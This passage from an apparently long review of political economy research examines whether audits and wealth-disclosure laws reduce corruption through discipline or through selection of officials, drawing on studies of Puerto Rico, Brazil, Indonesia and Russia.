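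The 2023 study's comparison between towns nevertheless suggests that discipline accounts for much of the fall. Timely reports had 80 to 95 per cent fewer findings of corruption in towns where control had passed between the parties, and 48 to 57 per cent fewer where one party had held the mayor's office for three terms or more. Mayors' fear of losing an election would explain this difference, but it is not obvious that slow auditing would.

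Voters responded only to the worst reports. The conference draft gives the share of mayors who ran again and won, at the election nearest the audit and at the one four years later.

| Corrupt findings per report | Nearest election, timely report | Nearest election, untimely report | Next election, timely report | Next election, untimely report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 40% | 44% | 20% |
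| Up to two | 20% | 22% | 28% | 19% |
| More than two | 9% | 18% | 9% | 26% |

Mayors gained nothing from a clean report at the nearest election and lost almost nothing from a moderately bad one. Only those with more than two findings did clearly worse when voters could read the report in time. Among mayors who ran again, each extra finding in a timely report reduced the chance of winning by 6 percentage points.

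The differences between columns are safer to use than the levels. In the 2023 data, only 28 per cent of the mayors who stood again won, yet only 37 per cent of all mayors were in their first term. If voters had voted out most mayors at each election, most mayors would have been in their first term.

The study's earliest evidence of selection comes from tax returns. Candidates in the 2000 and 2004 elections had to file theirs, and the researchers used past household earnings as a rough measure of ability. In towns with corrupt findings, each additional finding in a timely report was associated with a winner whose household had earned about $11,780 (27 per cent) more per person. If earnings measure ability, voters who learned of corruption replaced the mayor with someone more able. But earnings are a poor guide to honesty, and across all towns the difference was too imprecise to distinguish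 from chance.

### The next audit

If timely reports had put more honest people in office, those towns should still have had less corruption at the next audit. The conference draft does not clearly show that they did. Around the first election, towns with timely reports had 0.80 corrupt findings per report, compared with 2.17 in the other towns. At the next audit, the figures were 1.25 and 1.62, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

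The regressions control for whether the next report was itself timely, and the remaining difference is 0.16 of a finding, or 10 per cent. There was no difference in findings referred to the Department of Justice. In towns where the mayor had stood for re-election after the first audit, estimated corruption was slightly higher, but this difference could again be due to chance.

The audits may still have had a lasting effect. For those same towns, the draft could rule out a lasting fall of more than about a third, but not a smaller one. In the earlier example of a hundred officials, selection by a single announced audit cut thefts in the next term from 60 to 54, also a fall of 10 per cent. Selection on that scale could have occurred in Puerto Rico and gone undetected in a sample of 78 towns.

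The evidence is more useful for ruling out large improvements. If voters had used the reports to replace most corruptible mayors with honest ones, auditors should have found less corruption in the next audit.

### Living off a reputation

The researchers' explanation is that a mayor who has proved himself can safely slacken. The model in the conference draft has two types of politician. A "normal" one finds effort costly, but will work hard and not steal if enough depends on it. A "corrupt" one never makes the effort, whether from greed or incompetence. The model has no politician who is honest whatever the reward, so its normal politician would be classed as corruptible in other literature on this subject.

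Suppose that half of all new mayors are normal and half are corrupt, and that a mayor's job is to deliver a road. A normal newcomer delivers one 90 per cent of the time in a term with a timely audit and 70 per cent of the time in a term without one. Half of all terms have a timely audit, so normal newcomers deliver a road 80 per cent of the time on average. Corrupt mayors never do, so voters who elect a newcomer can expect a road 40 per cent of the time.

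If an audit has shown that a mayor is normal, voters would like him to keep delivering 80 per cent of the time, and might threaten to remove him if he did not. But if they expected even 60 per cent from him in future, they would do better to keep him after a bad term than to replace him with a newcomer. He knows this, so the threat would not worry him. Voters can credibly threaten to replace him only if they would lose nothing by doing so, which means that he delivers 40 per cent of the time, the same as a newcomer. He therefore slackens to that level, and voters re-elect him as long as he meets it.

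Suppose 100 towns have new mayors, 50 of them normal, and a timely audit. The normal mayors deliver 45 roads. The audit reveals which mayors are normal, so voters keep all 50 and replace the rest. Half of the 50 replacements are normal too, so 75 towns have a normal mayor in the next term. In another 100 such towns without a timely audit, normal mayors deliver 35 roads. Voters there can recognise a normal mayor only by his road, so they keep those 35 mayors and replace the other 65. Half of the replacements are normal, so about 67 towns then have a normal mayor.

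The audit has improved selection, but both sets of towns can expect 40 roads in the next term, because the proven mayors deliver 40 per cent of the time and the newcomers deliver at the same rate on average.

This outcome reproduces the main results: less corruption in the audited term, none of that improvement lasting into the next, and more re-elections later, because voters hold proven mayors to an easier standard. The model has many other possible outcomes, and the researchers chose this one because its threats are believable. The lack of a lasting effect follows from voters' indifference. If voters stayed loyal to good mayors or held grudges against bad ones, there would be no reason to expect the two sets of towns to be equally corrupt in the next term.

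### From "more competent" to "corruptible"

The project began as *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009), and its description of the mayors whom voters were choosing changed over time. In *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2011), audits seemed to help voters select "more competent politicians", who then used their better reputations to take more. The 2012 version (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2012) and IMT Lucca's abstract for an April 2013 seminar (IMT Lucca, 2013), both under the same title, kept that phrase. By 2016 the politicians were described as "responsive but corruptible".

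A blog post, *Audits of municipal governments and corruption (Puerto Rico)* (2013), reprints the reasoning behind the earlier phrase, which contrasts two views of politicians. In the first view, some politicians are virtuous and will govern well even when nobody is checking, so helping voters find them has lasting benefits. In the second, all politicians are opportunists who differ in ability, and the benefits of exposing them fade. The post calls the results "strong, if context-specific, evidence for the second view".

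The change may be mostly one of emphasis. Both "more competent" and "corruptible" could describe the normal politician in the model, who responds to incentives and takes what he can when they weaken. "More competent" emphasizes what voters gained from the audit, while "corruptible" emphasizes what they did not gain.

The phrases mean different things when applied to real mayors, though. If a mayor is more competent, there should be evidence of it outside the corruption figures, such as roads finished on time. The only evidence of that kind is data on the winners' earnings, which cover two elections. To show that voters had chosen corruptible mayors, researchers would need to follow individuals across terms, but even the results for towns where the mayor ran again do not separate the mayors who won from those who lost.

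A simpler explanation does not require selection. Every mayor may steal less when a report is due before his next election and more when it is not. Past audits would then not affect present conduct, which would explain why the researchers found no effect of the previous report after they controlled for the timing of the next one. The mayors could be the same people who would have held office without the audits.

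The model predicts that corruption will rise most after the cleanest reports, but chance would produce the same pattern. A town that has unusually few findings in one audit, partly by luck, will tend to have more in the next. In the draft's tests, this pattern did not differ significantly between towns with timely and untimely reports.

At the next election, mayors in towns with clean timely reports won 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in towns with clean untimely ones. Unlike simple relaxation, a lasting reputation predicts this gap. The gap is the study's best evidence that timely audits affected who stayed in office. That evidence is fragile, because the regression for all mayors found no significant effect, and the one that did find an effect covered only mayors who chose to stand again. In towns with the worst reports, mayors won less often after timely reports (9 per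 cent) than after untimely ones (26 per cent). The reason isn't obvious, since most of the mayors responsible had already left office in both groups.

The phrase "responsive but corruptible" therefore combines two claims. The first, that mayors on average responded to the audit calendar, is well supported. The second, that voters used the reports to select the responsive mayors, is plausible but weaker, because the data fit almost as well with no such selection.

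The data also provide little evidence about mayors who concealed corruption. Nobody in Puerto Rico independently estimated what the roads should have cost, as Olken did in Indonesia, so a mayor who hid his thefts well looks clean in every term. Some of the fall in reported corruption before elections could reflect better hiding rather than less theft, since a mayor who expects a timely report has more reason both to steal less and to hide what he steals. Corrupt findings returned at the next audit, which suggests that mayors had not learned to hide theft permanently, though they may have made the effort only when an election was near.

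### The towns next door

In their 2023 study, Bobonis and colleagues examined whether an audit in one town affected the mayors of neighbouring towns. They measured the share of each town's neighbours that had timely reports, which varied as the comptroller worked through the list. A town's own timely report reduced corruption there, as they expected, but timely reports in neighbouring towns increased it.

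Typically, about two thirds of a town's neighbours had timely reports, which raised findings against the town's mayor and vice-mayor by 34 per cent compared with having none. The rise was about 50 per cent where the mayor was past his first term (51 in the paper's introduction). For all municipal officials it was 10 per cent, which could be due to chance. The 30 per cent given in the abstract is therefore close to the result for mayors and well above the result for all officials.

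The spillover could undo much of the direct benefit. A timely report on a town meant 0.56 fewer findings against its mayor and vice-mayor, but timely reports on all its neighbours meant 0.40 more. Taken at face value, these figures imply only 0.16 fewer findings if the town and all its neighbours had timely reports. For all officials, the direct benefit was larger, at 1.34 fewer findings, and the spillover was smaller, at 0.30 more. That spillover also seemed to disappear in towns that had a timely report of their own.

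The researchers explain the spillover by assuming that mayors care whether their fellow mayors see them as public-spirited. Mayors cannot see one another's motives, so they judge each mayor by the average motives of everyone who behaves as he does. The reputational value of staying honest is then the difference between the average motives of honest mayors and those of corrupt ones.

Suppose ten mayors have public spirit scores of −10, −4, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. If only the highest scorer is honest, honest mayors average 10 and corrupt ones about −1.1, a gap of 11.1. If audits then make the next two highest scorers honest, the honest average drops to 5.3 and the corrupt average to −2.3, and the gap shrinks to 7.6. Corruption is now only slightly more shameful, while honesty earns less admiration, so a mayor who had stayed honest partly for the admiration has less reason to continue.

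The effect reverses where most mayors are honest. When nine of the ten mayors are honest instead of seven, the gap widens from 7.6 back to 11.1, because the only corrupt mayor left is the worst of the ten. Since 64 per cent of the audits in Puerto Rico found some corruption, the model predicts the harmful kind of spillover there. It also predicts the most spillover among mayors who worry least about re-election, which would explain why long-serving mayors reacted more.

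No data on what mayors thought of each other support this explanation, so the case for it depends on ruling out others, and some are hard to rule out. One is that corrupt contractors moved their business to neighbouring towns to avoid the auditors. Bobonis and colleagues reasoned that the spillover should then occur between towns controlled by the same party, where the networks are. They estimated a rise of 21 per cent from same-party neighbours and 11 per cent from the others, and could not reject the possibility that the two were equal. But with so few towns, that result is weak evidence that there is no difference, and the same-party estimate was larger, as displacement would predict.

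Another possibility is that voters compared their mayor with mayors of neighbouring towns. The researchers argue that this would have made mayors more careful, since voters who saw good services next door would demand the same at home. In Besley and Smart's model, however, such comparisons can lead a bad mayor to steal more. A better argument against this explanation is that such comparisons should have affected new mayors most, because their seats were less secure. In the estimates for mayors and vice-mayors, long-serving ones reacted more strongly than new ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

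Voters did not punish the extra corruption. When neighbouring towns had timely reports, long-serving mayors kept their seats at about the usual rate, and new mayors became 14 percentage points more likely to win. An audit programme can therefore affect whether mayors keep their seats in towns that its current reports do not cover. Here, the mayors whose conduct got worse were also the most firmly established. It is doubtful that this happens elsewhere, since research on Brazil's audits found that an audit in one town made mayors nearby steal less.

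## Randomly assigned audits in Brazil and Indonesia

Brazil's mayors, unlike Puerto Rico's, could not predict when they would next be audited. In 2003 the federal government set up a comptroller's office, the CGU, which chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. It held the draws in public in Brasília, alongside the national lottery. The first draw covered 26 municipalities and later ones 50 or 60, and only the largest cities were exempt. By February 2015, according to Avis and colleagues, the office had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

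After each draw, the office listed the federal money each selected town had received over the previous three or four years and picked at random which projects to examine, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent a week or two in the town. The office posted their report online and sent it to the town council, the federal police, prosecutors and the local courts.

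A town's chance of an audit averaged 1.3 per cent in any one lottery. Over a four-year term, it ranged from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro. A mayor could not have calculated these odds in advance, because the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget. There were seven in some years and one in others.

The first audits surprised the mayors. They covered the period from January 2001, when those mayors began their terms, more than two years before the lottery existed. Later mayors knew they might be audited, but not whether they would be.

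### What voters and parties did with the reports

The lottery also determined which mayors already had a published audit report when they faced the voters. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan 2008) used this to study the October 2004 municipal elections in 373 audited towns with a first-term mayor who could run again. EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, a brief from a research network, counts 205 towns audited before the vote, which leaves 168 audited afterwards.

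Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audit reports were equally bad. If auditors found three frauds in each of two towns, but only one town's voters could read about them before the election, a difference in the mayors' results should come from the publicity. Their 2006 draft of *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* reports that the audits reduced an incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent (from 40 in 100 to 32, for example), and by more in towns with radio stations.

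That average combines opposite effects, since voters punished mayors with bad reports and rewarded those with good ones. In Puerto Rico, a clean report did not help a mayor at the nearest election. A clean report in Brazil in 2004 was probably better evidence of character, because the mayor had spent much of the money before he knew that anyone would check.

Political parties reacted to the reports too. *Popularity shocks and political selection* (Cavalcanti, Daniele and Galletta, 2018) studied candidates for town councils in 1,321 audited municipalities at the 2004 and 2008 elections. A Brazilian candidate had to join a party at least a year before the vote, and parties had to submit their lists three months before it. A report published between those two deadlines could therefore affect which members a party chose as candidates, but not who had joined.

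When such a report showed little corruption, the council candidates of the mayor's coalition had about 4.5 months less schooling on average than in towns where a similar report came out at another time. When it showed a lot of corruption, they had about 4 months more. Cavalcanti and colleagues argue that well-educated candidates attract votes but cost a party more, for example in campaign money, so a party recruits more of them when it is in trouble and fewer when it feels safe.

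This is an unwelcome side effect of a good report, though it seems to have done little harm. The councillors who won were no different from those elected elsewhere, and voters still punished corrupt parties. Schooling is also a poor predictor of honesty.

The result helps explain why Avis and colleagues found no difference in the number of candidates or their education when they tested whether past audits changed who ran for mayor in races where the incumbent could not stand. They did not separate clean reports from damning ones. If clean reports lower the standard of candidates about as much as damning ones raise it, the average will show no change.

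### Restraint that ends with the last election

Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so a mayor in his second term cannot run for re-election. Few plan to run in a later election either. Of mayors in their second term in 2001–2004, 12 per cent were elected mayor again in 2008, and 9 per cent ran for higher office.

Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2010, an early version of a 2011 article) used reports from the first 11 lotteries to estimate how much of the audited money each town had lost to rigged contracts, diversion of funds and inflated prices. First-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less than second-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 in a town that received the average $2 million in federal transfers.

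Fear of the auditors can explain little of this restraint, since much of the spending took place before the lottery began. The restraint seems to have come from fear of voters, who can see an unfinished clinic for themselves. First-term mayors were no better than second-term ones at avoiding faults that voters would rarely notice, such as badly stored medicines. The gap in corruption between the two groups was wider where elections were competitive. It nearly disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, presumably because mayors in either term fear these.

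Second-term mayors were more corrupt than first-term mayors, even though they had already won reelection and many of the first-term mayors would later lose. The loss of the reelection incentive therefore outweighed any benefit from voters keeping more honest mayors.

Another possible explanation is that mayors who win twice are more capable, including at stealing. To test this, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with only those first-term mayors who went on to win in 2004, and the gap remained. This looks like good evidence that Brazilian voters were re-electing people who behaved only while they had an election ahead of them.

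However, every town in the study had its audit before the 2004 election. Some first-term mayors may have won re-election that year because their reports were clean, whereas the second-term mayors had won in 2000, when there were no reports. The 2004 winners could therefore look cleaner even if no mayor changed his behaviour.

The gap held in two other checks that do not have this problem. In one, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with towns where he had barely lost. In the other, they compared first-term and second-term mayors with equal political experience, which makes it less likely that the gap arises only because mayors learn to steal over time.

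Together, the results suggest that many re-elected mayors were corruptible. They do not show that audits put these mayors in office, since voters had re-elected them before the audits existed.

### When the auditors come back

Avis and colleagues compared first and repeat audits within each lottery and state. In 983 audits, about a fifth of them repeat visits, towns that had been audited before had 7.9 per cent fewer corrupt acts. Allowing for the margin of error, the reduction could be between about 3 and 13 per cent. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not measurably change.

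How much money this saves is much less certain. Avis and colleagues estimate R$355,000 per town per year, assuming that 30 per cent of a typical R$15 million in federal transfers was misused and that audits cut this by 7.9 per cent. In Cavalcanti and colleagues' data, which come from a different coding of the reports, only about 5 per cent of the audited money was misused. At that rate, the saving would be about R$60,000.

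The office exempted a town from the next several lotteries after an audit, so a mayor who knew the rules should have felt safer for a while. But mayors did not know the odds of an audit and may have judged them from experience.

In Avis and colleagues' model, a mayor starts with a guess about the risk of an audit and gives it as much weight as 20 terms of experience. If his guess is 13 per cent, an audit in the next term raises it to about 17 per cent, while a term without one lowers it to about 12 per cent.

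Evidence from neighbouring towns supports this explanation. Each additional previously audited neighbour reduced a town's corruption by 7.5 per cent if the town had an AM radio station. In towns without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect, which suggests that an audit deterred a mayor only if he heard about it. According to a political activist's blog, the mayor of São Bento left town in a small aeroplane in 2010 when the radio announced that police had arrested the mayor of nearby Satubinha after an audit.

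Mayors had reason to fear audits. After an audit, a town's annual chance of a police crackdown on corruption or a mayor's conviction rose by about 20 per cent, though this was only about half a percentage point on a base of 2.9 per cent. Nearly all of the increase was in towns with their own court district. Across Brazil, convictions of mayors for misconduct rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009, and a convicted mayor could not run for any office for at least five years.

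Some of the 7.9 per cent reduction could still be due to better hiding. Avis and colleagues checked whether towns with a past audit had switched between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or had moved spending to other sectors, and found no sign of either. Nor did they find less corruption when auditors returned to the same sectors as before. These are sensible tests, but they all rely on what auditors found, so they would not detect a mayor who had become good at hiding every kind of theft.

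### Dividing the effect

Avis and colleagues first tried to separate discipline from selection by comparing three groups of towns with towns that had no earlier audit.

| Towns with an earlier audit | Fewer corrupt acts at the later audit | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same mayor, same term | 12.7% | Discipline |
| Mayor re-elected since the earlier audit | 14.9% | Discipline and retention |
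| New mayor, elected when the old one could not run | 12.2% | Discipline and entry |

The first group had no election between the audits, so only discipline could explain its 12.7 per cent fall. Subtracting 12.7 from 14.9 leaves 2.2 per cent attributable to voters' choice of whom to keep, and subtracting it from 12.2 leaves roughly nothing attributable to a change in who runs.

This subtraction is valid only if discipline is equally strong in all three groups. The estimates are also imprecise, and the effect of retention could be as large as 15 per cent. The data alone therefore do not rule out a substantial selection effect.

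For a more precise answer, Avis and colleagues estimated a model of how mayors and voters behave. In it, mayors steal less if they think legal action is more likely or if they fear that voters will find out. For a second-term mayor, who has only legal action to fear, the best choice comes to

e = 1/(8γ) − 1

Here e is the natural logarithm of the number of corrupt acts he committed, and γ is the chance of legal action per unit of e. The 8 and the 1 come from the assumed penalty, which equals two terms' takings plus four times the amount he stole.

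The researchers estimated γ at 0.0245 without an audit and 0.0298 with one, so a mayor who sees a 13 per cent chance of an audit will use a value of about 0.0252. This reduces the average mayor's corrupt acts from about 60 to 53. That is a strong response to a slight change in risk, since his chance of facing legal action during the term would have risen only from about 10.0 to 10.3 per cent if he had carried on as before.

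To divide up the effect, the researchers switched off one channel at a time and recalculated how much mayors would steal.

| Channel | Reduction in corruption | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of legal action | 13.8% | 72% |
| Fear of losing the next election | 5.3% | 28% |
| Selection | 0.07% | under 1% |

The total of about 19 per cent is larger than the 7.9 per cent found earlier because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 7.9 per cent is the gap between towns with and without a past audit, all of which were subject to the lottery. The 19 per cent compares the actual programme with a hypothetical one in which audits never increased the risk of legal action or gave voters any information.

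The effect of selection in the last row is small mainly because few mayors could have been affected, so it is not good evidence that audits hardly affect who stays in office. Only 30 per cent of the sample were second-term mayors, and only 10 per cent of those had faced an audit in their previous term. Among this 3 per cent of mayors, selection reduced corruption by 2.4 per cent, which averages out to 0.07 per cent over the whole sample. If every town were audited every term, the average reduction from selection would be about ten times as large, but still below 1 per cent.

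The model also leaves out mayors who behave well only when watched, which matters more for the question of whether audits select badly. Its mayors differ in how much they steal for a given effort, but those in the same term who face the same odds of an audit all respond alike. In the model, voters who learn of corruption can only remove mayors who steal more than average. The estimate therefore measures how much audits help voters remove the greediest mayors, and could not have shown whether voters were keeping the most calculating ones.

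Separating legal from electoral fear depends on a different assumption, that second-term mayors do not care about elections. Anything that restrains them is then counted as fear of legal punishment, even if it is fear of disgrace or hope of a later career in politics. Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors likely to seek higher office reacted more strongly to audits, which supports the assumption, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a stronger reaction.

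The researchers also assume that audits do not change the candidate pool and that mayors revise their beliefs about the odds in the way described. They report that the division holds if mayors give their first guess a different weight, although the predictions about more frequent audits do not.

The exact percentages deserve less trust than the ranking of causes. Avis and colleagues attributed 94 per cent of the fall in corruption to "non-electoral costs" in a draft of July 2016, but 72 per cent in December, after revising the model. In both versions, they attributed most of the fall to the threat of something worse than losing an election.

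### The officials who stay when mayors go

Corrupt mayors have help, and the people who rigged contracts for a mayor can stay on after the town replaces him. Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, followed about 276,000 senior municipal officials in 1,121 audited towns from 2006 to 2015. They compared towns that had already been audited with towns that were audited later.

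Audits did not increase dismissals or voluntary departures, even where auditors had found the most corruption or where the mayor was likely to lose his job. Job security does not explain this, since in an ordinary year 30 per cent of these officials left and towns dismissed another 22 per cent, with peaks around elections. The comptroller's office could not dismiss anyone itself and had to rely on ministries, courts and the towns to act on its reports.

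The only improvement was in management. The most corrupt towns adopted slightly more good practices, such as formal procedures for recording contracts, and the improvement lasted four or five years. The gain was about 5 per cent of the average score on an index based on the towns' own survey answers.

The audits did not clear out corrupt officials, but Ferrali and Kim could not tell whether the threat of an audit restrained them. All the towns were in the lottery, so officials in a town still waiting for its first audit had the same reason to be careful as officials elsewhere. Few officials would be dismissed if the threat had already made most of them honest, or if it was empty and corrupt officials kept their jobs anyway.

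In a model of the officials' careers, their decisions to stay depended mostly on some constant benefit of public employment. That benefit could be satisfaction in the work or a steady illegal income, and the model did not establish which.

### Telling people that auditors are coming

Deterrence is easier to measure in an experiment that changes the threat of an audit. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that in a year it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lottery. This raised their risk of an audit that year by about 20 percentage points. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

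The warning had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on whether cash transfers went to eligible people. Perhaps officials were careful mainly where auditors could most easily prove wrongdoing. Or perhaps these services suffered more from incompetence than from theft, and the threat of an audit does less to reduce incompetence.

In Indonesia, villages that received Olken's warning knew they would be audited. The warning reduced losses by 8 percentage points, as described earlier, from about 24 per cent of reported spending, so about two thirds of the usual losses still occurred.

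One reason may be that punishment is not certain even when an audit is. Avis and colleagues cite Olken's own explanation that the audits mostly found mismanagement, not theft. The mayor in the earlier example behaves honestly because he knows that an audit is coming and that he will be fined if he steals. An audit that finds only poor record-keeping provides no grounds for a fine.

This may also be why the response in Brazil was so large even though the risk of an audit rose much less than in Indonesia. A Brazilian mayor who heard the CGU's warning in 2009 had seen other mayors lose their right to stand for office. The comparison is rough, since the Brazilian study covers all kinds of municipal purchases and the Indonesian study covers village roads.

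Olken's independent cost estimates were good at detecting inflated prices and missing materials, but they would miss some ways of profiting from a project. A village head who can no longer overcharge for gravel may give the paid work to his relatives instead. If they do the work at the normal wage, no money is missing, though the village may have got worse workers.

Both experiments measure discipline over a single project or a single year. Neither tracked how officials behaved after the threat of an audit had passed, or whether they kept their jobs.

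### Why the effect lasted in Brazil

Past audits reduced later corruption in Brazil by an estimated 8 per cent. In Puerto Rico, the estimated lasting fall after a timely report was slightly larger, at 10 per cent, but too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The two findings therefore conflict less than they appear to, even though the benefit in Puerto Rico seemed to have gone by the next audit.

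The studies also made different comparisons. The Brazilian study compared towns that had been audited with towns that had not, whereas every town in Puerto Rico was audited regularly. A Puerto Rican mayor with an untimely report had still been audited, so anything he learned from the experience would not show up as a difference between mayors with timely and untimely reports.

Brazil did not see the large temporary fall in corruption, of about two thirds, that Puerto Rico saw before elections. The natural explanation is that Brazil's audits came as a surprise, which Avis and colleagues give as an important difference between the two settings. Mayors who know the audit schedule can be careful in the years that the next timely report will cover and relax in the others. Under a lottery no year is safe, so mayors have less reason to vary their conduct from one term to the next.

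Brazilian mayors could not predict when they would be audited, which explains why they did not start stealing more at predictable times. It does not explain why mayors who had already been audited stole less than those who had not. They must have learned something from the audit. Mayors in Puerto Rico could learn little about timing from an audit, because everyone knew the order in which towns would be audited.

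Legal penalties probably matter in both Brazil and Puerto Rico. The comparison in Puerto Rico could not measure their effect, because the threat of prosecution was much the same whether a report came out before or after an election. The two sets of studies therefore do not show that mayors fear the courts in Brazil and only the voters in Puerto Rico.

Past audits in Brazil appear to have reduced corruption among second-term mayors by at least as much as among first-term mayors, though the estimates are imprecise. Elections do not easily explain this, because term limits mean that second-term mayors no longer have to satisfy voters. Term limits should therefore have made a lasting fall in corruption less likely than in Puerto Rico, where a mayor who relaxes after a good report must still face the next election. The result fits better with fear of prosecution, which continues through a mayor's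 last term.

The main reason to doubt that the effect of Brazil's programme would be permanent is that the programme was new. Mayors in the 2000s were learning about a new audit office just as convictions were rising quickly. If past audits work by correcting mayors' guesses about the risk, they should matter less once the risk is familiar. There was no sign of this in the period Avis and colleagues studied. An audit two or more terms earlier reduced corruption by 7.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for an audit one term earlier. But the programme was then only about ten years old, while Puerto Rico's comptroller had been auditing towns since 1953.

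## Who seeks public office when scrutiny rises

Researchers who study audits rarely observe the people who decide not to run for office or who retire early. But Avis and colleagues looked at who ran for mayor in Brazil after an audit and found no change on average.

Most of the evidence on entry and voluntary exit comes from scrutiny other than audits, chiefly inspection campaigns in government offices and laws that make politicians declare their wealth. These differ from audits. For example, an official fills in his own wealth declaration, which is of little use until someone checks it. But as with audits, a possible candidate has to decide whether the job is still worth having once outsiders can look into his affairs.

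### Russia's part-time councillors

Russia introduced wealth declarations in 2008 and 2009, under President Medvedev, for senior officials, members of parliament and full-time members of municipal councils. Councils have 7 to 40 members, of whom only two or three are full-time, so most councillors did not have to file until the government extended the law to part-timers in 2015. Part-timers then had to declare their income, spending, bank accounts, shares, property and vehicles every year, as well as the wealth of their spouses and dependent children. Part of each declaration was published online.

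Russian municipalities vote in different years, so some elected their councils shortly before the law changed and others shortly after. Szakonyi (2022), in *Indecent Disclosures*, used these staggered dates to study 25,642 elections. He compared the change from one election to the next in municipalities that the law had reached with the change in those it had not, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. He found that the law led to roughly 25 per cent fewer incumbents seeking re-election and 10 per cent fewer candidates with suspicious financial histories.

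The 25 per cent figure is easy to misread. In a blog post about the study, *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures*, Szakonyi wrote that roughly a quarter of incumbents declined to run, which sounds as if one councillor in four left office. The numbers are smaller in *Anti-Corruption Campaigns and Political Selection* (Szakonyi 2018), an earlier draft presented as slides.

The draft covers two elections in each of about 12,600 municipalities. Where both elections came before the law, the share of part-time incumbents who stood again rose by about 10 percentage points between them. Where the second election came after the law, the share rose by only about 3 points. The difference is the law's estimated effect, a reduction of 6 to 7 points. In the municipalities that the law reached, about 28% of these incumbents had stood at the earlier election, so a 7-point reduction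 is about a quarter of that share.

As a check, Szakonyi looked at full-time councillors, who had been filing declarations for years and so had no new reason to leave. Their share fell by 2 to 3 points in the same comparison, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But if the fall was real, something other than the law was making councillors leave, and it could explain up to half of the effect on part-timers.

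The fall was the same for members of United Russia, the ruling party, as for the opposition, so the government was probably not using the law mainly to drive out its rivals.

### Were the leavers corrupt?

Unlike the count of resignations in Florida, the Russian comparison accounts for how many councillors leave in an ordinary year. It still lacks a measure of each councillor's honesty, and Szakonyi acknowledges in his blog post that researchers have yet to develop individual measures of corruption in Russia. He does not claim to show that the law reduced corruption.

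His closest measure of tax evasion is a candidate's occupation. People who run small businesses in Russia deal mostly in cash and can hide income from the tax office more easily than someone on a government salary, so he treats them as likely tax evaders. In the draft, entrepreneurs' share of candidates fell by 0.6 to 0.8 of a percentage point after the law. The share of company directors, whom he expected to be less affected, fell by 0.4 of a point, which could be due to chance. The two results are too close to show that the law affected entrepreneurs more.

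Szakonyi's comparison between regions, ranked by tax audits per head, is more persuasive. The entrepreneurs' share fell by 1.7 points in regions with many audits and hardly changed in the others. The published study also found larger effects where the media were freer and law enforcement had more capacity. Candidates who simply disliked publicity would stay away in every region, so this pattern suggests that people feared what a check would find.

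But some of them may have had nothing to hide. The slides put the number of Russian businesspeople in jail at more than 100,000. An honest shopkeeper in a region with aggressive tax inspectors might reasonably fear that a public list of his assets would invite extortion or a false charge. His decision not to stand would look the same in the data as a tax evader's.

No similar test exists for the incumbents who left. Some may have worried about old crimes, and others may have seen no further chance to make money. A part-time councillor might have left just to avoid listing his wife's bank accounts every year.

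A disclosure law should also deter some dishonest people more than others. As Szakonyi notes, a candidate can put his assets in a shell company or in someone else's name, though this costs money and he has to trust whoever holds them. The law therefore most discourages those who cannot easily hide their wealth. Even if fewer dishonest people run for office, a larger share of those who do will be hiding assets.

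### When the government keeps the file

In the models described earlier, voters who learn of a theft vote the thief out. The outcome could be quite different if the information goes to someone who does not want honest officials. Most of what a Russian official declares is available only to law enforcement, and a government that wants obedience may find a corrupt politician useful because it can threaten to expose him.

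Szakonyi (2024), in *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, looked for such politicians in the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. He compared deputies' declarations with insurance and traffic-police records of luxury cars. Of the 969 deputies who served between 2010 and 2021, 28 had undeclared luxury cars. On average over their time in office, 207 deputies had family cars worth more than the family's official annual income, another sign of hidden income. One deputy drove two Bentleys and a Mercedes-Benz on an official income of about $30,000.

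228 deputies, or 24 per cent, showed one sign or the other. Szakonyi calls them "kompromat deputies", from the Russian word for compromising material. These deputies were also more likely than others to have plagiarised their dissertations, which suggests that the measure picks up dishonesty and not just an interest in cars.

On average, these deputies missed 176 more votes, proposed two fewer bills and asked 25 fewer questions than other deputies. In the three opposition parties, those with hidden wealth also voted for the government's bills more often than their party colleagues and were more likely to lobby for the security services. There was no such difference within United Russia, but its deputies supported government bills 99.9 per cent of the time, which left almost no room for one.

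The opposition deputies may have supported the government because it could prosecute them. Or they may have supported it first and received chances to enrich themselves as a reward. Szakonyi does not describe the link as causal, and either order would fit his argument that the government tolerates corruption in exchange for loyalty.

Compromised deputies were about 9 percentage points less likely to stand again and 11 points less likely to keep their seats, when about half of all deputies kept theirs. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the government prefers such deputies. Neither voters nor the courts seem to have been responsible, since voters did not punish these deputies in the 2016 district elections and only ten deputies lost their immunity from prosecution between 2008 and 2021. Szakonyi's explanation is that parties replace these deputies before they cause a scandal,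 and that some deputies prefer to take their money and leave.

Deputies with hidden wealth who left the Duma were as likely as other departing deputies to work in government afterwards, often in the upper house or a regional parliament. Those who stayed got leadership posts and good places on the party lists. The government could therefore benefit from having compromised people in parliament without needing to keep any one of them there for long.

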